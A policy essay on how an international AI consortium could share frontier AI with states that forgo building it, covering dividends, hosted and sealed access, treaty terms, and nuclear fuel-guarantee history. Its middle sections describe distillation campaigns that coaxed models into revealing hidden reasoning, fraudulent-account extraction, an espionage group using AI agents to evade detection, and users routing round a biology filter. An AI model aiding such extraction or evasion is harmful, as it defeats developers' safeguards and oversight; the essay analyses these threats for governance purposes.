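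Any state with fewer than about 43 million people gets more from the half divided equally among states than from the half divided by population. The formula is a compromise between treating states equally and treating people equally, but it is an odd way to pay for restraint. Tuvalu, which could not build frontier AI, would receive a fortune, while India, which might be able to, would receive about $6 per citizen, the price of nine days of ChatGPT Plus in January 2025. Dividing the whole 10 per cent by population would be fairer to individuals, but each person would still get only $12. The United States would receive 52 per cent, or $520 billion, which is about $1,500 per American, though it would also make the largest investment.

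The formula also gives recipient states a reason to want each other excluded. The 10 per cent belongs to the states in good standing, so when one loses that status, the others divide its share. Fixing each state's entitlement and holding any forfeited money in reserve would remove this incentive.

All these sums assume there is a profit to divide. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. A project that spends its income on the next model could go for years without declaring a profit. It could also sell cheaply to its own members, who would benefit from the low prices instead of a dividend. Or it could pass its intellectual property to a private company, as Forethought's draft permits, and that company would make the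 profit. A recipient state would be safer with a share of revenue, counted before reinvestment and including whatever the contractors earn from the models.

Promises to share future wealth have a mixed record. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise in advance, when doing so costs them little, to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. OpenAI adopted a similar commitment, capping investors' returns with the excess going to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to drop the cap to attract investors. Governments have done little better with foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

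### Hosted access and local operators

Most recipient states would gain more from using a frontier model than from a dividend of a few dollars per person. In a plan for a joint project between the United States and its allies, Belfield describes two ways to provide access. Users could send requests directly to the project's computers, or the project could transfer the model's weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating state. That company or agency would adapt the model to particular needs and offer it to users there.

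Direct use exposes the weights to fewer people, but it leaves the state with nothing if the connection stops. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) call such access "fragile and reversible" in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper for the G7. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, lists subtler dangers than a complete cut-off: a supplier can hold back its best capabilities, take users' data, build its own values into the model or impose poor terms of trade. Even a well-meaning supplier may restrict access too much. Ho and colleagues point out that companies limit access to their models partly to prevent imitation, which can rule out socially valuable uses that need deeper access.

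Hosted access also helps only people who can reach it and pay for it. About a third of the world has no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of a leading model cost $18 at early 2025 prices, or about 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. That level of performance has since become cheaper, but a monopoly would not have to pass on later savings. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes development funds, run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional banks, to pay for infrastructure and research. A recipient state with poor networks may need such a fund before it can use anything else it is offered.

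A licensed national operator solves some of these problems. It can keep data in the country, adapt the model to local law and languages, and keep running when an undersea cable breaks. Belfield compares this route to a central plant that enriches uranium to a low level and ships it to power stations abroad. Inspectors would monitor the operators, as they now monitor reactors, to prevent anyone from copying the weights or fine-tuning the model in ways that give it dangerous abilities.

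The comparison with reactor fuel is weaker than it looks. A reactor uses up its fuel, so the buyer must return for more and the supplier keeps some influence, whereas a model does not wear out. Model weights can also be copied, unlike uranium. A state that wanted to make a bomb from reactor fuel would still need a plant to enrich it further or to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. An operator with the weights already has the finished product and may need only modest further training to change what it does.

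Security is a further difficulty. Belfield noted in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Stopping a capable state takes the fourth or fifth. Belfield's route would serve a limited group of allies, but a guarantee to every state could create well over a hundred operators, and a thief would need to succeed against only one.

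The consortium could reduce this risk by running the local data centre itself. The recipient's data would stay in the country, and the state could seize the chips if relations broke down. The state would then have the frontier model too, unless the consortium could erase the weights from abroad and leave it with hardware on which to run older open models. The 1946 plan protected states by spreading stockpiles among them, but a uranium stockpile remains useful to whoever seizes it, and a locked data centre may not. Local hosting therefore protects a state well against accidents but poorly against a supplier's decision to cut it off.

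### Sealed weights

Sealing is meant to let a state possess a model without being able to misuse it. The consortium encrypts the weights and places the key inside a protected part of particular chips. Those chips decrypt the weights internally, run the model and release only its answers. The state has the file and the machine, but it cannot read the weights, change them or move them to other chips.

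How far this loosens the consortium's hold depends on how long the licence lasts. If the chips need a fresh signed permission every month to keep working, the consortium can end the supply by withholding it, and the state gains only a few weeks' warning. A one-year licence gives the state a year to bargain, find substitutes or move essential services to older models. That is a real improvement on hosted access that can end within a day, but a state would need several years to rebuild a frontier programme.

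If the licence has no expiry, the consortium can no longer switch the model off, but the seal still prevents copying and alteration. The consortium therefore keeps control over the model itself but loses the control over its use that normally comes with it, because it no longer sees the requests. It cannot block a dangerous user or correct a flaw discovered later unless the state agrees to install an update.

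The seal has to hold against a government that owns the building, employs the engineers and has decades to try to break it. Dennis and colleagues say that controls built into hardware need substantial further research, and Baker and colleagues also have doubts about them. One failure anywhere would permanently turn a sealed model into an open one. A prudent consortium would therefore seal only models it could tolerate losing, which in practice means older ones.

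However, an older model quickly falls behind. If the consortium's training compute kept growing fivefold a year, which Epoch AI estimates is the recent pace, a two-year-old sealed model would have been trained with one twenty-fifth of the compute used for the newest model. It would be worth having as a reserve because it could keep hospitals and tax offices running through a dispute, but it would not keep a country's industry or defences level with those of consortium members.

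Splitting the keys could improve on both designs. In Forethought's plan, each founding member holds part of the encrypted weights and two-thirds of the founders must agree to decrypt them, which protects the other founders against an American takeover. Recipient states hold no part and don't get this protection. Giving them a share of the keys that control shutdown is one of several ways to make it harder to cut them off. A later section compares these options.

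### Compute and open weights

Computing power is scarce outside a few countries. Martinet and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, which leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else. The consortium could supply states with computing power as cloud time or as chips. Cloud time is flexible, and Dennis and colleagues point out that it can be "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn" by the provider. Chips that a state owns are harder to take back. Belfield suggests that once the joint project has trained a model on its newest chips, it could sell or transfer them to licensed bodies in participating states and buy the next generation for itself.

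A state could use such chips to run models and to train small ones, but the monopoly limits their value. The permitted size of a training run may keep falling, as the previous section explained, and inference chips are of little use without a good model to run. Compute also needs electricity and skilled people, and Dennis and colleagues warn that any one of these resources may do little good without the others. Chips are therefore best treated as an addition to sealed or open weights.

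If the consortium gives states chips, it must again verify how they are used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that spreading computing capacity to many states could make it harder to coordinate on responsible use. Policymakers might prefer, it adds, to keep chips where governments are strong enough to prevent misuse and diversion, though it accepts that some poorer states meet this test. A treaty that promises something to every state cannot easily apply such a test, but it could send chips to inspected regional centres that several states share.

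Open weights would give recipient states the most freedom, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asked governments to commit to them at the Indian AI summit of February 2026. But users could remove the safeguards (the next section covers misuse), and the consortium could not offer open weights as a reward for compliance because everyone would have access to them. It might still release a model's weights after several years, once the model's abilities had become commonplace.

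Even publishing the weights does not make a state independent for long. The state keeps the weights it already has, but the consortium can stop publishing new ones. The same is true of money, chips and discoveries. Every benefit in the table has to be renewed as long as the frontier keeps moving. The forms of delivery differ in how much a state would have left if the consortium stopped renewing them, and how long that would last.

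This favours a mixture. A state could take hosted access to current models for ordinary work, a sealed or open older model within its borders for services that must not stop, and a share of revenue to spend as it likes. The consortium would keep control of its most dangerous systems and could still cut off a state's hosted access, but the cut-off would do less harm because the state would still have a model only a few years behind.

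### What the access guarantee must specify

Governments have agreed more easily on the principle of sharing AI than on the terms. The New Delhi Declaration, which 86 countries including the United States and China endorsed in February 2026, rests on the premise that all humanity should share AI equitably, according to The National (2026). An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), covers benefits in a single sentence. States promise to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute them, so a state that received nothing could hardly prove a breach.

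Bioni and colleagues ask instead for enforceable guarantees, with binding access rights and continuity clauses. A state can enforce such a right only if it can show that it received less than the treaty promised. The treaty's text therefore has to settle at least six matters besides money.

Promising states "the latest generation" of models is a poor standard, because the consortium decides what counts as a generation and could supply a weaker version under the same name. A better clause would promise any model that the consortium or its members use for civilian work, and let independent testers compare the recipients' version with the members' version. The consortium will need an exception for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. The exception should restrict specific abilities for all users alike, so that nobody can use it to single out one country.

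Any delay in giving states a model should be counted from when the consortium or a member first puts it to practical use, because a public release might never come. If training compute keeps growing at the pace Epoch AI measured, a one-year delay would permanently leave recipients with models trained on a fifth of the compute used for the newest ones. A six-month delay would leave them with somewhat less than half. A short delay for safety testing is reasonable, but members should have to wait as well.

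**How much compute.** Access to a model is of little use if a ministry can send it only a few requests a day. A fixed quantity of compute would be easy to verify but would soon be worth little, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year. A percentage of the consortium's total inference capacity would hold its value better, if recipients could audit the total. Small states would also need a minimum, because a share based on population would give Tuvalu only about one millionth of the total given to all recipients.

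As a monopoly, the consortium would have no market price to copy when deciding what to charge. It could follow the rule in Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which keeps charges as low as possible and excludes research and development costs. It could also charge recipients no more than members pay, or vary prices with national income, as some online services do. Dennis and colleagues warn that users in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower rate, but the consortium could avoid most of this by selling in bulk to governments, which would then be responsible for resale.

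The access guarantee must say which uses it covers. The IAEA's statute, which Belfield quotes, requires the agency to ensure as far as it can that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". Copying that rule would deny frontier AI to recipients' armed forces, while the forces of consortium members might still have it. Recipients would then rely for their safety on promises such as Forethought's that nobody will use the project's AI to violate another country's sovereignty. If the guarantee restricts military use, recipients should ask for the same restriction to bind members. The guarantee must also say whether police and intelligence services may use the models, how far a state may adapt them, and whether the consortium may read or keep a state's requests, because a government does not have full use of a model if it must reveal its draft budget or negotiating position to get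 help with it.

**Who comes first in a shortage.** Disasters, wars or excess demand could leave too little capacity for everyone. Suppose that members normally use 80 per cent of capacity and recipients use 20 per cent. If a fifth of the total is lost, recipients get nothing if members have priority, whereas everyone loses a fifth if cuts are proportional. Precedent favours those who pay. In the F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield takes as a model, three tiers of partner reflect financial contributions, technology transfer and the order of access. Recipient states contribute their restraint instead, and they should expect to come last unless the treaty gives them priority in return. A reasonable compromise would protect a minimum for hospitals, power grids and other essential services in every state, then cut all remaining use in proportion.

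## Keeping access from becoming a way to build

A recipient state could use the consortium's models to regain the ability to build frontier AI. It could train its own model on their answers, have them do AI research, or train engineers and build data centres in the course of running them. To keep its monopoly, the consortium has to guard against all three, and the safeguards make the service worse for people who only want to use it.

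### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers to a large number of questions and train another model, the student, to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Outsiders can also do it through hosted access, without seeing the weights.

Distillation can take far less compute than training from scratch. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training a model with 8 billion weights from scratch takes about 1.2 million hours of chip time, while distilling one takes about 622 hours. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the first run takes roughly 10^24 FLOP, which is around MAGIC's limit. The second takes less than 10^21, which even MIRI's draft would allow without supervision, so a limit on compute alone would not catch it. However, a model of that size is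 far from the frontier, and a larger student model needs more compute.

A student model, meaning one trained on another model's outputs, learns more from the other model's reasoning than from its answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested a small open model that solved under 1 per cent of a set of grade-school maths problems. Training on questions and answers raised its score to 3 per cent, while training on the step-by-step reasoning of three commercial models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. Reasoning helped much less on harder competition problems, where the student scored 12 to 16 per cent with it and 11 per cent with questions and answers alone. Companies now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, but students in the same experiments still learned something from summaries.

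The companies' own accounts give an idea of the scale. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported that Anthropic, in a June letter to US senators, attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to people linked to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave even larger counts.

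| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 attempts from 4,000 accounts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated conversations until the reasoning appeared, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign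 but offered no hard evidence.

In September, three American security agencies went further in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", and a recipient state might well accuse the consortium of the same thing.

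The counts of exchanges come from companies accusing their competitors, and they do not measure how much the student models learned. The Chinese companies also trained large models on their own chips, which a recipient state could not do. Anthropic itself argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that a determined developer can collect the outputs, but weaker evidence that a state below the compute limit could use them to get close to the frontier. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Developers held to small training runs would probably be further behind.

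That might be enough for a consortium that only wants to stay ahead, but not for one that wants to keep others from gaining a dangerous ability. In its research, Anthropic found that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Filtering out dangerous topics would therefore not make the remaining answers safe to train on. The original model's safeguards also do not carry over to the student.

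An access guarantee would also make the outputs much easier to collect, because a government would have millions of real users and wouldn't need thousands of false accounts, as Alibaba's operators did. If 10 million people each sent ten requests a day, their country would match Alibaba's three-month total in about a day and a half. The national operator described in the previous section could save the exchanges. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi have already done something similar by feeding their own customers' conversations into Claude and training on the results, and that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

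A treaty would therefore need a rule against collecting the outputs of the consortium's models to train general-purpose models, whatever the size of the training run, and inspectors would need to examine training data as well as chips. The rule should cover only deliberate collection, because people publish text and code that AI has written, and almost any new model trained on public data will learn a little from the consortium's models by accident.

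The consortium could also license recipient states to distil small or specialised models from a teacher model it had approved. These states would then have useful systems to run at home and less excuse for taking outputs secretly. Hedlin suggests a similar arrangement in which American companies with closed models sell distillation rights to American developers of open ones.

### Research done by the supplied models

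A state barred from training a frontier model could still ask one how to get more out of a small training run. Chinese companies already use American models to develop their own. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and advance research on model design. Zhipu used it to write tasks, provide solutions, run tests and grade other models' outputs. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs. The American agencies add that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for internal software development.

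Current models can evidently do much of the everyday work of building a model. These cases do not show how much time the companies saved, but the Epoch AI figures on OpenAI's Codex project, cited earlier, suggest that AI's help is growing quickly.

This would mainly help a recipient state make up for a shortage of researchers. A country with fifty AI researchers could rent the equivalent of many more, although it would still lack the compute for a frontier run. The extra research capacity would be most useful for reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett's estimates suggest that much of that work could fit below the compute limit, in which case the consortium would be helping recipients make its own limit obsolete.

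The consortium could instruct its models to refuse AI research, but most of that research consists of programming, statistics and data cleaning. A refusal broad enough to stop it would also stop a hospital that is building a model to read scans, and could interfere with help on ordinary software, one of the most valuable things a recipient state gets. A narrow refusal would let users split a project into harmless-looking pieces. To detect this, the consortium would have to compare requests from many users in the same country, which means more surveillance.

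### What the nuclear record suggests about latency

Even a state that hosts models only for permitted uses learns to run large data centres, adapt models to local needs and secure the weights, and it trains people who could do the same for a programme of its own. This gives the state latency, the ability to build a forbidden technology quickly if it decides to. Political scientists have studied the same problem in nuclear energy by asking whether states that receive peaceful help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

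Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to test whether they made weapons programmes more likely. States that received civilian help were more likely both to start a programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. In a simple comparison, states with at least one agreement were several times as likely to start a programme as states with none. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains scientists and lowers the expected cost of a weapons effort, which tempts leaders when a threat appears.

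Agreements are a crude measure of help, because some lead to very little. A government that already wants a bomb may also seek civilian help as a first step, in which case the ambition causes the agreement. Only about twenty states have ever seriously pursued a weapons programme, so even a severalfold increase in the risk leaves most recipients without one.

Kroenig (2009) studied a narrower kind of help in *Importing the Bomb*. This "sensitive" assistance meant help designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that could make such material by enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Using data from 1951 to 2000, Kroenig found that states that received it were considerably more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. About a dozen states have received such help, and four of them (China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) have built a bomb,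 although North Korea's first test came after the data end. Japan and Brazil received help with sensitive plants and did not build one. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two could change the result. Some recipients had also sought the help because they had already decided to build a bomb.

The third study is the closest to the case of an AI consortium because the help came from an international body. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supports nuclear methods in medicine, farming and energy. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to engage in a weapons programme. This is evidence against the view that international supervision makes assistance safe, but the study has the same weakness as the other two, since governments choose which projects to request.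 The projects were also small compared with the cost of a weapons programme, so some of the association may reflect what those governments already intended.

Other researchers doubt that the link is strong. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes add technical capacity, but they also draw foreign attention, which makes a secret project easier to detect, and make sanctions more painful for a state that relies on imported fuel and parts. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, retested many published explanations and found that most did little to explain or predict which states sought nuclear weapons.

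Together, the studies give more reason to worry about help with the dangerous step itself than about civilian help in general. For AI, that would mean withholding training software, knowledge of training methods and staff exchanges with the consortium's laboratories, while being more relaxed about ordinary use. Miller's argument is also somewhat reassuring, because a state whose hospitals and banks run on the consortium's models would have a lot to lose from being caught. But a model's ordinary answers can be used to train another model, which is called distillation, and the nuclear studies cover nothing similar because electricity from a reactor doesn't help anyone learn to enrich uranium.

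### Cyber and biological misuse

A state that doesn't want to build frontier AI might still use its access to break into networks or make a pathogen more dangerous. The consortium would therefore have to limit access even if its monopoly were perfectly secure.

Anthropic's September report describes an espionage group that used Claude to automate much of its work. The group's activity was consistent with public reporting on a known Russian operation. It planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. AI agents monitored whether security software had detected the group's tools, and rebuilt the tools when it had.

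The biological cases are harder to judge. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's automatic filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be done at a military institute, could have helped with vaccines but could also have made a virus spread more easily. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists meant harm.

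Many of these users worked for public institutions. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Under an access guarantee, a government entitled to the service could therefore also be the user the consortium worries about most. The United States has already interrupted supply once over fear of misuse, when it briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026.

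Anthropic concludes that filters cannot reliably tell good intentions from harmful ones in advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A treaty could adopt this approach if a joint panel approved laboratories using published criteria and applied the same criteria to consortium members' laboratories. If the consortium alone decided whom to trust, it could hold back a country's medical research for commercial or political reasons.

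One advantage of a monopoly is that a single supplier could apply the same safeguards to everything it offers. Zhipu's staff gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that they considered less protected. Under a monopoly, users could still fall back on older open-weight models.

### What the safeguards cost their users

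The most basic safeguard is knowing who the users are. Anthropic asks some account holders to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries, and bans those who fail. Under a treaty, governments could check identities, since they already issue passports and tax numbers. But a journalist or opposition politician might then hesitate to use a service that links each question to their name, particularly if the government also runs the national operator.

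Identity checks do little against a state that collects its own citizens' exchanges with the models, so the consortium would also have to monitor what users do. According to Semafor, OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to find users who score its models' responses, try to extract the models' reasoning, or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Channels that keep no record of requests protect confidentiality, but the platform serving the life scientists used one to hide its traffic.

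Monitoring can expose sensitive data to whoever runs the model. When Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic could see that a user probably linked to the Chinese army had loaded surveillance data on one person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Requests forwarded by DeepSeek exposed live credentials for a Russian government database. A recipient state whose ministries used hosted access would send comparable material every day to a body run by other governments, possibly including rivals. Automatic screening inside the country, with people reviewing only flagged requests and a log that the state can audit, would reduce the exposure. The consortium would still need to see enough to investigate a suspected violation.

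Limits on use are hard to set because legitimate use can look like distillation. The American agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits and for traffic as heavy as a large enterprise's. A newly connected hospital network or tax office would look much the same. A whole country's normal traffic can also hide a distillation campaign, so a national cap low enough to prevent one would block the ordinary use that the guarantee is meant to protect. Limits on individual users make more sense, combined with checks on whether anyone is pooling the results.

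The consortium can also withhold abilities. Anthropic restricts a wide range of biological questions on Fable 5, including some that legitimate researchers would ask. Claude also now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds. The summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training, but they also give an official less information for checking why a model recommended refusing a benefit or closing a bridge.

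A more troubling safeguard is to secretly make the answers worse. The American agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, and Google says its defences can degrade the performance of student models. A private company may reasonably treat a fraudulent customer this way, but a supplier bound by treaty would undermine the guarantee by doing so, because a recipient state could never be sure it was getting the model it had been promised. A doctor could also get bad answers because of a mistaken suspicion. The treaty should require the consortium to refuse openly, give a reason and allow an appeal, even though open refusals help cheats learn what triggers them.

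### Whether this is still open access

Such a service would be more accurately called supervised access. Everyone could use it for most purposes, but they would have to identify themselves, and the supplier could examine their requests and refuse some. Several restrictions would also apply only to recipient states. The consortium would distil its own models and use them for AI research while forbidding recipients to do either.

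This inequality follows from the monopoly, so it is not by itself a breach of the bargain. Restrictions that go beyond it deserve suspicion. If hospitals, universities and ministries in member states face the same identity checks, monitoring and refusals as those in recipient states, the recipients have given up building but can use the models on equal terms. If members' institutions get a private, unfiltered model, recipients have also accepted a second-class service. The independent testers proposed in the previous section could check for this by sending identical requests from both kinds of state.

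Effective safeguards would also weaken the recipients' position in a dispute. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, describes a future where companies learn to prevent distillation, progress is fast and the gap between the best models and the alternatives widens. The United States would then have the incentive and the ability to restrict access. At present, suppliers have less reason to cut off a customer because a cheap imitation will appear within months. A state that agrees to strict controls on distillation gives up that protection, and it should ask for a stronger guarantee of supply in return.

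## How nuclear fuel guarantees were kept and broken

Suppliers of reactor fuel have made promises much like the consortium's access guarantee, and events have tested some of them. The fuel trade grew out of "Atoms for Peace", the plan President Eisenhower presented to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. His plan led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957 and, instead of the monopoly Baruch had wanted, to governments selling one another reactors and fuel in return for promises of peaceful use. According to the IAEA expert group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the plan also spread civilian nuclear knowledge widely enough to raise fears that someone would use it for weapons.

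For about two decades the United States was the main supplier of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc. Gaseous diffusion, the only enrichment method in commercial use, required huge plants and secret technology, so most buyers had no other supplier. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts because it had already sold all its capacity. By then European governments were building their own supply through two joint companies, Urenco (owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) and Eurodif (led by France).

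### Fuel for India's Tarapur reactors

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India promised to use no other enriched uranium in them and accepted safeguards on the fuel. The IAEA took over those safeguards in 1971. The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, described these terms to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in the debate *Reported Decision of US Govt. to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). India had tied the power station to one supplier, much as a recipient state would tie itself to the consortium.

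In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argues that Canada had every right to suspend its side of the deal, because India had guaranteed that it would use CIRUS peacefully. By the summer of 1976, according to Sarkar's *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* (2019), the American government could no longer deny that India might have used American material in the test.

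Deliveries to Tarapur had already slowed. Rao traced the delays to 1975, when the United States changed its internal procedures. The two governments agreed a delivery schedule in September 1976, but a consignment of 7.6 tonnes due a year later did not arrive on time. In January 1978 President Carter promised the Indian parliament that the fuel would come. In March Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha that the Americans had held the consignment back while Congress considered a non-proliferation bill.

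The bill became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act that same month. It made continued supply conditional on the buyer placing all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards within two years. Joseph Nye, a State Department official, explained this condition in testimony later quoted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports. India had accepted inspectors at Tarapur but would not open all its other plants to them. By November 1978, two more fuel requests were waiting, for 16.8 and 19.8 tonnes, the government told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house.

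In June 1980 Carter overruled the NRC and approved two annual shipments. Warren Christopher, the Deputy Secretary of State, warned Congress that if it blocked them, India would probably consider itself free of its 1963 obligations and might extract plutonium from the American fuel it already had. Congress let the shipments go ahead, and the administration promised that later ones would have to comply with the new law. Only one had arrived by April 1981, when American officials told an Indian delegation that they could offer no hope of further supplies.

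India argued that the agreement had the force of a treaty, so the United States could not change it with a domestic law. Rao said some delays had been so long that they almost amounted to default. The American officials replied that their own law bound them and suggested ending the agreement amicably, but they never formally renounced it. An Indian editorial, Girilal Jain Archive's *Breach of an agreement*, accepted that there had been no formal breach but argued that the new condition had in effect cancelled the agreement.

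The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against nuclear proliferation, held India responsible. Its legal brief *Tarapur*, written about nine years before the agreement was due to end, argued that India was already in breach because India claimed a right to use the station's plutonium for any purpose after 1993, including weapons. No court ruled on the dispute. When a member of parliament suggested going to the International Court of Justice, Rao answered that India did not want to go to any court.

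The two governments eventually agreed that France would take over the supply, and French fuel arrived in May 1983. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) records that President Bush promised in 2005 to work towards full civil nuclear cooperation, although India had tested weapons again in 1998 and still had not signed the NPT.

Congress changed the conditions of supply after India had committed itself to an American supplier. Congress had a serious reason, because India's 1974 test had shown that civilian help could lead to a nuclear explosive, but the test did not violate the Tarapur agreement. India also had some bargaining power, because it had tested a substitute fuel of its own, it held spent fuel that Washington did not want it to reprocess, and France could supply fuel instead. Under a monopoly on frontier AI, a recipient state would have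 no other seller.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Iran looked better protected than India, because it owned part of the plant that was to supply it. Eurodif, a partnership of France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran, enriched uranium for its members at a single site in France. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. The French state guaranteed repayment, according to the case summary *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, and Iran acquired 10 per cent of Eurodif's capital with a right to the same share of its uranium. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* explains that Iran held this stake by owning 40 per cent of Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment.

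Eurodif began production in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. In June Iran's new government said it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would buy no more enriched uranium. It demanded repayment of the loan with interest. The French side argued Iran had repudiated its agreements and owed more than the $180 million for enrichment that the Shah had ordered. French companies asked the courts to freeze the loan repayments as security for their claims, while Iran claimed immunity from such measures as a state.

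The dispute lasted twelve years and became linked to other disputes. In November 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* reported that French officials hoped a settlement would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon. France agreed to repay $330 million and send the rest of the dispute to arbitration, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*. MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991) reported that, in a related case over a cancelled nuclear power station, arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay three French companies $716 million.

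At the end of 1991 the governments settled. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer. Consumer prices in the United States had nearly tripled since 1974, so Iran's $1.6 billion bought less than the original loan would have in 1974.

By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and asked for uranium under the old contract. France refused to deliver, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was under Western sanctions at the time. It kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif. Iran's government has cited the refusal ever since as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich its own uranium.

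The history supports only part of that complaint. Iran cancelled the deliveries in 1979, so it cannot blame France for the lack of deliveries in the 1980s. The later refusal is harder to judge. An expired contract is a good legal reason not to deliver, but a supplier that wanted the business could have offered a new one, and politics made that unlikely. Tarapur suggests that a treaty should stop suppliers from adding conditions while a guarantee is in force, at least without releasing the buyer from its own promises. The Iranian case suggests that the treaty should also settle in advance what happens to a state that leaves after a change of government and later wants to return.

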